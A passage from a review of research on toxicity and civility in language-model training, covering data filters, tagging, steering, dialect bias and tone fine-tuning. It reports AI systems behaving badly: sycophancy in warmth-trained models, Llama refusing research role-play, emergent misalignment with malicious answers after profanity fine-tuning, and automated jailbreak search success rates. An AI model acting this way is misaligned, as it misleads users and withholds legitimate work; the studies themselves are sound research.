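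*Dolma* (2024) documents a corpus of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) built to train OLMo, a family of open English-language models. The team trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexually explicit and similar content, on labelled comments from Wikipedia talk pages released by Jigsaw. They ran both on every sentence of their web text and deleted sentences that scored above 0.4, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text. A much stricter cut-off of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent and generally produced better models, but the team chose the looser one to keep the corpus large enough. Deleting sentences keeps the rest of the page, but it can remove an insult and leave the reply to it.

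Dolma includes 80 billion tokens from Reddit. The tone of this text may depend less on the hate classifier than on simpler rules. The team dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, comments with fewer than three votes, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit communities. The length rule removes typical one-line insults, but also one-line apologies. The team also stored each comment as a separate document because this gave better test results than keeping threads together. As a result, few of these comments appear in training alongside the remarks that provoked them.

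*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the initial filtering steps for the web text of a later model in the same series. These steps remove pages with banned words in their addresses, about 1 percent of the total, and then apply rules on length, repetition and unusual characters. None of them assesses tone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that it filters adult pages by address alone because classifiers that read the content tend to remove too much text from minorities, and word lists remove legal and medical pages.

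Two recent European projects do use toxicity classifiers. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each. Removing a fixed share avoids the problem that Nogara and colleagues found with Perspective, where the same cut-off would have removed far more German text than English. But it also removes 5 percent of a language's documents even if all of them are polite.

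*Common Corpus* (2025) describes the other project, which filters old books and newspapers as well as modern text. The team trained its classifier, Celadon, on public-domain texts labelled by a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. People labelled only a small set, which the team used to adjust Llama's instructions. Celadon performs about as well as Llama and scores 100,000 texts in five minutes instead of 3.4 hours. The labels cover violence and discrimination based on origin, gender, religion and disability, so they measure something closer to intolerance than to incivility. In principle, a polite Victorian essay against women's suffrage should score higher on these labels than a rude theatre review.

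Other projects often rely on Jigsaw's data or its Perspective classifier. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a classifier trained on 320,000 of Jigsaw's labelled examples with the stated aim of matching Perspective. In the Japanese project described in *LLM-jp* (2024), people labelled the texts, but a classifier trained on texts with Perspective scores above 0.3 had selected many of the texts for them to label. Labels made to help moderate comment sections therefore affect which web pages, in several languages, a model is trained on.

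### The price of a stricter filter

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of filtering by training models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered text. The researchers scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a cut-off. The table gives their results for a version of C4 without the word filter, as percentage changes from a model trained on the whole dataset.

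| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

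The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model somewhat worse at detecting toxicity and answering questions. The last row shows the reverse experiment, in which the researchers removed the least toxic documents. That model wrote more toxic text but was better at both tasks. Longpre and colleagues recommend this reverse filter to anyone building a model for moderation.

The fall in detection was uneven, though it looks modest overall. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of a dataset of hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier. All the models had been trained further on labelled examples for these tests, but this did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. A moderator's assistant trained on heavily filtered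 text would probably detect obvious abuse well and disguised abuse less well.

The drop in question answering may have little to do with toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of the text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that training on less data could explain the drop. However, they also tested quality filters, which keep pages that resemble books and Wikipedia, and one of these improved question answering by 1.2 percent despite removing 27 percent of C4. It also raised toxic output by 11.1 percent, so a developer who filters only for quality may unintentionally get a ruder model.

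This is partly because toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, another large collection the researchers used, books had some of the highest quality scores and the most profanity and sexual content. C4 documents that Perspective classed as toxic were 2.5 times as long as the others. A filter on whole documents therefore removes novels in which characters insult each other, along with the comment threads it was meant for.

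The Dolma team viewed filtering more favourably because their content filters improved a model of similar size. The different results may be because the Dolma filters deleted sentences instead of documents and targeted explicit material separately. Much of the explicit text on the web is probably repetitive advertising that teaches a model little. Both teams tested general abilities, such as answering questions or completing a description of an everyday event. These tests would not show whether a model had lost the ability to write a convincing quarrel.

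### Tagging text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep the uncivil text and label it as uncivil. This applies Niu and Bansal's politeness-label method to pretraining.

The idea follows from how a model learns probabilities. Suppose 4 percent of texts are toxic, and after the word "you" the next word is "idiot" 10 percent of the time in toxic texts and 0.1 percent of the time in the others. Without tags, the model learns the average:

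$$0.04\times 0.10+0.96\times 0.001\approx 0.005$$

The chance of "idiot" is only half a percent. But if the prompt is hostile, the text is much more likely to be toxic, say with a probability of 0.8, and the chance of "idiot" rises to about 8 percent. If every text carries a correct tag, the model can learn separate probabilities for the word in toxic and civil text. Putting the civil tag in front of the prompt should then bring the chance closer to 0.1 percent, though a hostile prompt may still raise it.

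Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, compared tagging with filtering on models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Overall, 4.14 percent of samples scored 0.5 or more, but the share was 18 percent in one collection of books and below 1 percent on Wikipedia. They tried tags that gave a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and tags that used a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They tagged most samples at the two ends of the scale and none in the middle, which left about 65 percent of samples untagged when they used the sentence tags.

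For comparison, they filtered out the 4.14 percent and replaced it with non-toxic samples, which is a fairer test of filtering than shrinking the corpus. Filtering this way did not reduce average accuracy on five general language tasks, and it lowered the probability of at least one toxic continuation among 25 by 17 percent. The sentence tags lowered that probability by 61 percent, to 0.14, and slightly improved the detection of offensive text.

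Nearly all of that improvement depended on putting the civil tag in front of the prompt. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, at about 7 percent, which is worse than filtering. The company that runs a chatbot can add the tag to every conversation, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out or use the toxic tag. However, being able to choose the tag would also let a novelist ask for an abusive character.

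Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used Detoxify to score each sentence in 1.95 million documents for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. A model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 learned to predict the markers together with the text. In 4,096 passages that the model generated from the "good" marker, the average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

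They also tested filtering and three other ways of using the scores in training. Filtering also reduced toxicity well, but the filtered model was less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, while the tagged model was as accurate as the ordinary one. The tagged model's vocabulary was slightly less varied, but not enough to make its text repetitive.

The timing of the tags also mattered. When Korbak and colleagues trained a model normally on half the text and added tags for the second half, it stayed clearly more toxic than a model trained with tags from the start. Adding them only for the last tenth worked even less well. This suggests that it is easier for a model to learn rudeness as a separate category than to learn it as normal and correct it afterwards. The tags did not protect the model completely, however. When the researchers used another language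 model to search for prompts that provoked abuse, toxicity was still rising after ten rounds, although it remained far below the ordinary model's.

Detoxify supplied both the tags and the final scores, which is the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The language model also had only 124 million parameters. However, Google has used the method on a larger scale. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that Google used a fixed version of Perspective to tag part of the training text for its PaLM 2 model.

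### Adding text from 4chan

Tagging keeps the toxic text that a corpus already has. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added more. They trained one-billion-parameter models with OLMo's design on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

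They then steered 30 attention heads with inference-time intervention and tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. In the table, toxicity is the Perspective score from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise shows damage to its general ability.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Gehman prompts | Loss |
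|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Written instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
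| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10 percent 4chan text. At higher percentages it rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

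Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the advantage of the model trained with 4chan text, because the same strength damages that model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23 and its perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which have similar losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the prompts from Gehman and colleagues (14.3 against 13.3). At weaker settings it does better on both sets, so the advantage is real, but its size depends on the prompts and the steering strength.

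The results for DPO are perhaps more convincing, since the loss hardly changed. After DPO on a general set of preferences, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on the other prompts, with a loss of 2.71. The model with 10 percent 4chan text scored 27.5 and 13.0, with a loss of 2.73. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the model with 4chan text did only slightly better on ToxiGen, scoring 37.6 compared with 39.3 for the clean model.

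### Why rare ideas may be harder to steer

Li and colleagues explain their result by the way a model stores ideas. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with, say, medical language, then steering away from toxicity also steers away from medicine. They define the entanglement of feature i as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

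where each v is an arrow of length 1 that marks a feature's direction. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. With an entanglement of 0.9, moving the activation one unit along the toxic direction moves it 0.9 units along some other feature's direction. With 0.2, the side effect is much smaller.

They tested the idea on a tiny model with four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple programs that each produced four different sequences of symbols, which makes 12 features. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't all be at right angles. Even with the best possible arrangement, the average entanglement is at least

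$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

Li and colleagues trained ten models on each of several data mixtures, starting with few sequences from one program and gradually adding more. When these sequences were rare, their features were more entangled than the others. As the sequences became more common, the entanglement of their features fell toward the average for the others, about 0.8. Li and colleagues infer that toxicity is similarly entangled in a model that has seen little toxic text, and that steering therefore also disturbs other things.

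There is some evidence for this in the larger models. Simple classifiers that read individual attention heads were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan posts than in the one trained on none. The model trained on 4chan posts also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matters more for steering. But a more accurate classifier does not prove that the direction is less entangled. Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model, which was not trained on English.

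The main experiment also lacks a model trained with an equal amount of polite forum text in place of the 4chan posts, which would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. Because the amount of C4 was constant, the models with 4chan posts had more training text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, and much more of it was informal conversation. The clean model had probably seen some abuse too, since filtering with a list of obscenities can't catch all of it.

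Perspective scored all the output, so its usual faults apply here. One billion parameters is also small. A much larger model trained on far more text might learn a distinct representation of toxicity from the little toxic text that gets past a filter, in which case adding more would gain nothing. Or it might have room to learn a better representation. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right proportion by experiment, and they don't recommend 25 percent.

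Without steering, an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the one trained with 10 percent 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference between the two steered models could be due to chance.

Whether to filter therefore depends partly on who will use the model and how. A company that controls every conversation can apply the steering each time, so it might benefit from including some abusive text in the training data. If the company publishes the model's parameters, other people can run the model without steering and get the version that scored 49.5. DPO changes the parameters, so its effect would remain in the published model, although Lee and colleagues found it easy to undo.

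### Fine-tuning on political comments

Pretraining is too expensive for most teams, so they fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand comments. Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to see how the source of the comments affects the political arguments it writes. They used Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, which were often uncivil, and posts from r/ChangeMyView, a heavily moderated Reddit community where people ask others to change their minds. They report that the model trained on Reddit posts wrote safer but rhetorically rigid arguments, and that training on both sources made the tone more hostile and toxic.

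The posts come from CLAPTON, a corpus of 16,845 tweets and 8,682 Reddit posts. Its labels record whether a post justifies its claims, whether it invites a response, and whether it is uncivil. CLAPTON defines incivility as language that is "abusive, racist, threatening, or exaggerating". This definition covers both tone and intolerance, and it adds exaggeration, which most definitions would not count as uncivil. "This bill will ruin every family in America" could count as uncivil in CLAPTON, but it fits none of the five categories that Coe, Kenski and Rains looked for.

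In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance* (2024), researchers gave each model key phrases from a real post and asked it to write a Twitter or Reddit comment that either justified a claim or asked a question. Some prompts also told it to be respectful and avoid swearing. Perspective then scored the output for toxicity and several good qualities. The table shows average scores from a revised draft of the study.

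| Text | Toxicity | Respect | Compassion | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts by people | 0.180 | 0.582 | 0.606 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5 shown a few Reddit posts | 0.064 | 0.557 | 0.468 | 0.939 |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Reddit | 0.210 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.760 |
| Twitter and Reddit posts by people | 0.187 | 0.480 | 0.437 | 0.509 |
| GPT-3.5 shown a few of both | 0.073 | 0.538 | 0.429 | 0.929 |
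| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on both | 0.176 | 0.440 | 0.430 | 0.614 |

These toxicity scores don't support the claim about mixed data. The model trained on both sources scored 0.176, slightly below the people it imitated and below the model trained on Reddit alone. It did score lower for respect and compassion, but so did the posts it was trained on. The table shows most clearly that fine-tuning on real comments made the model roughly as toxic as people. When GPT-3.5 was only given examples in its prompt, its toxicity was less than half as high. Further training on ordinary political talk evidently removed the courtesy the model had acquired in earlier training.

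The draft's sample comments fit the published conclusion better. The model trained on both sources accused other users of being paid "RussianBot" accounts. This is plainly hostile but contains no profanity, so Perspective may have given it a low score. A few examples can't show how often this happened, and human ratings of the output would settle the matter better than more toxicity scores.

The first draft, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation* (2024), is less reliable. Its toxicity scores range only from 0.176 to 0.194. It says the instruction to be respectful raised the respect score from 0.218 to 0.482 and the compassion score from 0.292 to 0.438, but its table lists the higher scores under data with the uncivil posts removed, not under a different instruction. Those higher scores are also almost identical to the scores that the revised draft gives for posts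 written by people, so the apparent gain may have come from scoring the wrong texts.

The evidence for rigidity is a count of phrases expressing agreement or disagreement in a small sample of counter-arguments on Twitter topics. Those written by people contained 12 phrases of each kind, and the fine-tuned model's contained four of each. GPT-3.5 without examples or fine-tuning, the least toxic setting, used none. The counts are tiny and a language model did the labelling, but they suggest that arguments from the least toxic setting hardly engaged with anyone. Fine-tuning on real comments brought back some of this engagement along with the toxicity.

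Instructions to be polite had a similar drawback. One result began "Let's start a conversation and share ideas", which the researchers describe as robotic. The model had made the sentence courteous but left the accusation "#sheisacrook" among the hashtags at the end.

Churina and Jaidka also prepared a version of CLAPTON meant to exclude uncivil posts, which could have tested filtering directly. It has 1,557 fewer posts than the full corpus, but the draft's percentages imply that the posts labelled as justifying a claim alone include about 2,600 uncivil ones, so many probably remained. The revised draft reports results for this version only with prompting, where toxicity was 0.076 when the prompt included a few examples, about the same as with the full corpus. The draft gives no scores for a model fine-tuned on the cleaned posts, so it is unclear whether removing the uncivil comments would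 have kept the model courteous while it learned to disagree.

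## What a civil register costs in expressive range

The main reason for developers to want a civil model is that people seem to argue better with someone respectful. But GPT-3.5's politest political arguments hardly engaged with anyone, so developers can reasonably question whether they want one.

### Respectful arguments and the replies they get

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, ran an experiment with 3,303 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant wrote a political position and the reasons for it, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether its supposed author backed the participant's party, the opposing party or neither.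 The participant then replied.

The researchers called a reply high-quality if it was respectful, free of partisan attacks, and either gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise. A respectful counterargument raised the share of such replies by nine percentage points, evidence by six, and openness to compromise by five. The estimated share was 47 percent with all four features at their best and 24 percent with all four at their worst.

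The doubling depends on a respectful tone, willingness to compromise, use of evidence and no mention of a party. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025), a news item about the study, attributes it only to the first two. Tone alone accounts for the nine points, and part of that follows from the definition, because a reply had to be respectful to count and people tend to answer in the tone in which they were addressed.

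Participants who received a disrespectful counterargument thought it was weaker and its author less well informed, regardless of its content. Those who received a respectful one were more open to other views on the issue, but no more likely to change their own position. A disrespectful tone didn't cancel the benefits of evidence or compromise. These results come from a single exchange about an issue the participant cared about, where opinions are presumably hardest to change.

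In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had two language models, instead of people, debate a topic, such as whether to ban gambling, until one convinced the other. In some debates, they instructed one model to be toxic. The table shows the average number of arguments the models exchanged and how often the toxic model won.

| Model | No toxicity | Mild | Moderate | Heavy | Toxic agent won |
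|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | – | 60–61% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 7.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 61–64% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 74–75% |

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold count the longer debates as a harm of incivility, but a longer debate is worse only if quick agreement is good, and the toxic agent usually won. People in the experiment with GPT-4's counterarguments did not give in to rudeness in this way. The model agents may have given in because their training rewards agreeing with whoever they are talking to. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about human debate, though it suggests that a model should learn to withstand rudeness as well as avoid being rude.

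The researchers also suggest that larger models cope better with toxicity, but at the moderate level the smallest model, Mistral, did slightly better than the mid-sized GPT-OSS. Debates grew by 58 percent for Mistral, 63 percent for GPT-OSS and 25 percent for Llama.

### Justified incivility

An essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog criticises civility as a norm without defending incivility, though it grants that people can use incivility to vent righteous anger, show solidarity with victims and resist injustice. Demands for civility have often served to silence people. Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery found abolitionist arguments offensive and dismissed them as uncivil. A century later, opponents of the civil rights movement used calls for "law and order" against peaceful protesters.

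The essay also objects that "civility" has too many meanings. In 2018 the owner of a Virginia restaurant asked Donald Trump's press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, to leave during her meal. The owner spoke to Sanders in private, explained why and offered the food for free. By a dictionary definition based on politeness, this was at least partly civil, yet commentators on both sides assumed it was uncivil and argued over whether it was justified.

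These objections also apply to incivility labels. The definition by Coe, Kenski and Rains covers only an *unnecessarily* disrespectful tone, which seems to allow disrespect that serves a good purpose. But their five categories have no such exception. An accusation of lying counts as uncivil whether or not the person lied, and a rater who sees only one comment usually can't check. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to penalise a true accusation as much as a false one.

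Most rude comments are unlike abolitionist speeches. The history shows that a rule against incivility needs exceptions, but not that people would argue better without it. The essay proposes replacing civility with a standard of nonviolent communication, which would also rule out a lot of online abuse.

Training a language model to be civil seems to take away nobody's voice when the model speaks for itself, since a chatbot answering a question about taxes is not a citizen with a grievance to express. But it can limit what people express when the model writes on their behalf, such as for a tenant who wants an angry letter to a landlord or a protester who wants a slogan, or when it judges or rewrites what they have written. Shahid and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than people to prioritise politeness when deciding which comments were constructive. A forum that used such a model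 to rank comments would apply the model's standard of tone to its members.

How much expressive range a model loses by keeping to a civil register depends on whose words it is producing. The loss may hardly matter in a chatbot's own answers, but it can matter a great deal in a letter written for a user, a character's lines or a reply to someone who speaks a different dialect.

### Dialects and minority speech

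Classifiers often mistake African American English for abuse, so a generator trained with their help may learn to avoid the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They detoxified the model in four ways, all using labels from the Civil Comments dataset: further training on civil comments, two kinds of steering, and a filter that picked the least toxic of ten outputs.

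PPLM, one of the steering methods tested, raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

A single word can cause an increase that large. The perplexity of a text with n words is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{-1/n}$$

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. If steering makes one word in a ten-word tweet a million times less likely and leaves the rest alone, perplexity rises by a factor of 1,000,000 to the power of 1/10, or about 4. So the model may still predict most of a tweet about gay people perfectly well and fail only at the word "gay". That would be bad enough, because a model that almost never produces the word can't write about the subject.

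The gap also grew as steering got stronger. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. With GeDi, the other steering method, at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Perplexity exaggerates the loss of quality a reader would notice, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse when the prompt was in African American English. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject. GeDi continued one tweet, about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

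Some of the damage probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets. This can't fully explain the gap between dialects, though, because both sets of prompts came from tweets with the same content.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found similar losses in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on C4 with progressively stricter Perspective filters, the strictest of which kept only 22 percent of the documents. They also tried PPLM and a filter on the output. As toxicity scores fell, the models became disproportionately worse at predicting text about marginalised groups, even positive text, and text in their dialects.

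People who rated the output agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but they increasingly disagreed with the high automatic scores that remained. Once abuse is rare, most high scores may be false alarms, as with the filters on pretraining text. On harmless prompts, the best combination of methods had already cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 44 percent to 1 percent, so there was little left to gain.

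Both studies used old models and toxicity classifiers. Current assistants get much of their tone from preference training, which often uses a reward model (a program trained on people's choices between two replies). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language, their term for the dialect.

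The 17 reward models picked the better reply less often after translation into the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that supplied a PIN higher when it was in the dialect. A model trained with that reward could be less safe, as well as less fluent, for people who write in the dialect.

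All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English than to the translated versions, but the translations may be part of the reason. In an earlier evaluation, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of texts produced by some of the same translation rules at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred the dialect and two showed no clear preference. However, the models scored each of these texts without the prompt they normally need. The preference for mainstream English is therefore less certain than the drop in accuracy, although the drop also depends on the translations.

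Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in the dialect. Whether users would prefer replies in the dialect is unclear, since a chatbot that imitates its user's dialect can seem mocking. Mire and colleagues leave the question to further work with speakers of the dialect. Still, a user who asks for a short story or a text message in the dialect needs a model that can write it well.

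### Villains and drill sergeants

Fiction needs unpleasant characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, was classed as a moral paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*, as a villain. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene.

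Another language model then looked for moments when the performance didn't fit the character and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T$$

where D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the worst of them and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has one lapse of severity 3 scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

The models could play villains, but they slipped out of character slightly more than when they played paragons. On average, paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, and one extra lapse of the mildest kind lowers a score by 0.5.

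The models' failures suggest that a lack of rudeness was not the main problem. Models had the most trouble with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and they often replaced a villain's scheming with crude aggression. Their performance dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, who can be courteous. A model that had only learned to avoid incivility should have done the opposite and played villains who scheme well but stay civil.

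Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. Manipulative characters may simply be harder to write, since the writer has to keep track of both what the character wants and what they pretend to want. The language model that judged the performances presumably had safety training as well.

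*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blog post about fine-tuning experiments, offers more direct, if informal, evidence about register. It reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 would not swear when asked to imitate a sailor, a biker or a drill sergeant, but did when explicitly told to swear. A novelist who wanted a foul-mouthed sergeant from these models would therefore have to ask for the swearing. Comedy probably suffers more, because the rudeness in a roast or a satire is often the joke, and a comedian who had to specify every insult would get little help from the model.

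### Simulating real arguments

Social scientists increasingly use language models to imitate people, which requires models that can be as rude as people. The experiment on respectful counterarguments depended on GPT-4 being able to write disrespectful ones. If GPT-4 had softened them, the two versions would have been more alike and the researchers would have underestimated the benefit of respect.

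Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold ran into this limit. They have no results for Llama at the heavy level of toxicity because it refused to produce enough of those debates, while GPT-OSS and Mistral completed nearly all of theirs. The models' worst results are therefore not comparable. Llama's worst slowdown from toxicity was 25 percent, compared with 74 and 143 percent for the other two models, but its figure excludes the heavy level.

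A refusal leaves a visible gap in the data. It is worse if a model agrees to play an angry commenter but writes a mildly annoyed one, because the simulated forum will look calmer than a real one and nobody will know. When researchers only showed GPT-3.5 a few real political comments, it wrote comments less than half as toxic as the originals. A platform that tested a new moderation policy on such a simulation could easily mistake the milder comments for evidence that the policy worked.

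### Training for warmth

These losses are harder to accept if training for tone has other effects too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested for such effects in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing the meaning or facts. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewrites and asked them questions with known answers.

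Warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. On average, warmth training raised the probability of an error by 7.4 points, and by 11.9 points if the user said they were sad.

The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. They scored almost the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

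Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers repeated the training on three of the models with "cold" rewrites of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The harm therefore came from warmth, not from fine-tuning or changing the style in itself.

The result for cold models is encouraging for developers who want a civil model, because a cold reply is not a rude one. "No, the capital is Paris" contains no insult, profanity or accusation, and it would count as civil under every definition based on disrespect. Warmth requires much more than civility, as politeness did in Niu and Bansal's chatbot. But a developer who asks for civility may get warmth, for example because the people who compare replies prefer the friendlier one. The respect label used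 by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues includes courtesy toward views different from one's own, so it might also reward a model for being gentle with a false belief. A team that uses such labels should check whether the model still corrects people.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. People soften bad news and tell white lies to their friends, and a model that learns to sound like a friend may pick up these habits. The researchers propose training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not tested this.

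### Profane but helpful answers

The blog post about profanity describes the opposite experiment. Its author had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about Wikipedia topics, then had another model add swear words without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that were hostile to the reader or disparaged a group. The author fine-tuned Llama on the roughly 2,000 answers that passed.

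Besides swearing, the new model was gruff and sometimes incoherent, and it gave unusual answers to questions unrelated to the training topics. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed extreme redistribution of wealth. When a user said they were bored, it swore at them and then offered to help. The author read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and considered about ten clearly malicious, compared with none from the model before this training. In one of the 75, the model demanded the user's help in tracking down a woman and described her in degrading terms.

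This looks like emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The best-known example is a model that recommended violence after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to a "toxic persona" inside the model, which such training strengthens. The profane model's answers fit this explanation, since nearly all of them could have come from one kind of person, who swears a lot and doesn't care what others think. In human writing, swearing tends to occur alongside certain attitudes, and the model seems to have learned them together.

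The experiment is small, though, and its result was hard to measure. The automatic judge gave low scores to harmless answers that contained profanity, even after the author told it to consider only the content. One enthusiastic and obscene description of the Svalbard seed vault got 10 out of 100 under the original instructions. Some of the apparent misalignment was just swearing, so the author read the worst answers by hand.

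*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless answers written by people, so some of these effects may not require profanity. A little more fine-tuning easily reversed the misalignment from training on bad code or advice. It might also work on the profane model, but the blog post's author had not yet tried it.

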